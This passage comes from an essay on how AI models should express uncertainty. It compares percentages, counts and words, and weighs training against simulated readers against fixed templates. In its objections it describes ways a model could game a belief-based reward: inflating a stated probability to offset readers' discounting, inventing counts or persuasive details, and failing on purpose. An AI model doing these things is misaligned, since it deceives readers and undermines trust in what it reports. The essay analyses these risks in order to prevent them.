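The spread matters because readers differ. If the true chance is p, the average penalty across many readers is

p(1 − p) + (average b − p)² + variance of b

The last two parts depend on the wording. Suppose readers take "likely" to mean 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 13 points, as in the experiment with intelligence reports. For a true chance of 70%, the word adds 0.13², or 0.017, to the penalty. If the same readers take "70%" to mean 75% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the percentage adds only 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005, even though their average reading is accurate for the word and 5 points too high for the percentage.

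The same score could guide a choice between formats:

1. The system settles on a chance, from a calibrated estimate or a record of checked answers.
2. The model receives that chance with a description of the task and the reader, such as a patient asking about a dose or an engineer checking an alarm.
3. It writes a message with a percentage, a count or a word.
4. A reader states a belief or makes a decision, and the reward depends on how accurate the belief or how good the decision is.

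The earlier example of a monitor with a 90% hit rate, where only 4.3% of flags were correct, shows what such training might teach. Suppose that 4% of readers work out the correct figure when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies, the averages in the 2017 meta-analysis, and that everyone else mistakes the hit rate for the answer. A message using probabilities would then add about 0.70 to the penalty, and one using natural frequencies about 0.56. A message stating "4.3% of flags like this are correct" would add almost nothing if readers believed it. The model would probably learn to do the calculation itself and keep the counts for readers who want to check it.

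No one seems to have published training of this kind that uses frequencies. Band and colleagues came closest. They based their confidence statements on counts of drafts, but their model expressed them as percentages and words.

### Objections to training on belief

A simulated reader may not make human mistakes. If it does Bayesian arithmetic perfectly, probabilities and natural frequencies will give it the same belief, so training will not favor either format. Language models also tend to read words such as "likely" as higher probabilities than people do. In a small sample from Band and colleagues, the confidence that two people took from the same paragraph had a correlation of 0.89, while the correlation between people and Claude, the simulated reader, was 0.63.

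The remedy is to train the simulated reader on beliefs that ordinary people have reported, including people with low numeracy, and to keep testing the results on new people. LACIE gives some reason for optimism, because a model trained with a simulated listener did help real listeners. But those listeners were accepting or rejecting trivia answers, which requires no arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work for alarms.

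A more serious objection is that the model could learn to exaggerate. If readers subtract 10 points from whatever an AI system states, a model with a 70% chance of being right must state 80% for them to believe 70%. A reward based on what readers believe would score that answer highest. But the stated number would be false, like Nizri and colleagues' adjusted forecasts, and would mislead readers who take it literally. Someone who thinks accurate beliefs are the whole purpose of communication might still defend the exaggeration.

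Adding a penalty for the false number does not fully solve the problem. If the two penalties have equal weight, the model does best by stating 75%, halfway between the truth and the number that corrects for the discount. It works better to fix the number first and let training change only how the model presents it, for example by naming the reference class or adding a sentence about the size of the record. Readers who still discount the number may then be somewhat wrong, but they have a true statement to learn from.

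Training a model to be understood may also teach it to invent counts. People trust larger denominators, so "140 of 200 answers like this were right" may persuade readers better than "70%". The score depends only on whether the reader's belief is accurate, so the model gets the same reward whether or not anyone checked 200 answers. Developers can prevent this by having software insert counts from a stored log and block any count that has no entry there.

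Readers also adapt, and Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for an AI system's consistent bias. A model trained to offset readers' tendency to discount its numbers would mislead those who had since stopped discounting them, and developers would have to retrain it repeatedly as readers learned. Honest numbers avoid this problem, because a reader who has learned that 70% means 70% does not need to relearn it. This is a reason to keep the meaning of the numbers fixed, though wording that makes them easier to understand should stay useful.

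### Fixed rules and displays instead of training

Much of this could be done without training a model on readers. Software can put the model's estimate into a sentence that people have already tested, such as "About 70% of answers like this one are right." Designers can inspect and correct such a rule quickly, and it also works with models that outsiders cannot retrain. Duan and colleagues' fitted table, which converts a model's words into numbers, is one such rule. Yeh and colleagues instead rewrite the finished answer so that its wording matches a calibrated estimate.

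Rules for presenting uncertainty are only as good as the numbers they are applied to. A template that prints "70%" for answers that are right half the time presents the error more clearly but doesn't correct it. Training a model to give accurate probabilities is therefore worthwhile however the system presents them. Liu and Cohan found that a model's hedges change meaning between subjects, which is another reason to start from a number rather than the model's own choice of words.

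Templates are weakest in long answers. A biography may contain ten claims, each with a different chance of being correct, and a percentage after each would be tiresome to read. A label at the end also leaves the tone of the answer unchanged. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models invent details, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema, that make a wrong answer sound credible. Unlike a template, reader-based training can discourage these cues. For a single answer or an alarm, a fixed rule seems the better choice today, because it is easy to test its wording and block false counts.

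### What developers ask of their models

Developers also train models using documents that describe how the models should express confidence. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is, and should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. This standard covers both what Claude states and what readers come to believe, so it would rule out stating 80% for a 70% chance, even if readers discount the figure, as well as giving a correct count chosen to alarm them. The constitution does not specify whether to use percentages, counts or words.

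OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. The more specific 2025 version ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike LACIE's ranking, it never places a wrong answer above a right one, so it doesn't reward a model for failing on purpose. But a ranking doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it drops a hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

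The 2025 version also told models to mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to use everyday language unless the user asked for numbers or they were standard in the field. The first instruction fits the evidence on decisions well. The second favours words such as "likely", which readers interpret very differently, so a user deciding whether to check a dose may still have to ask for the number.
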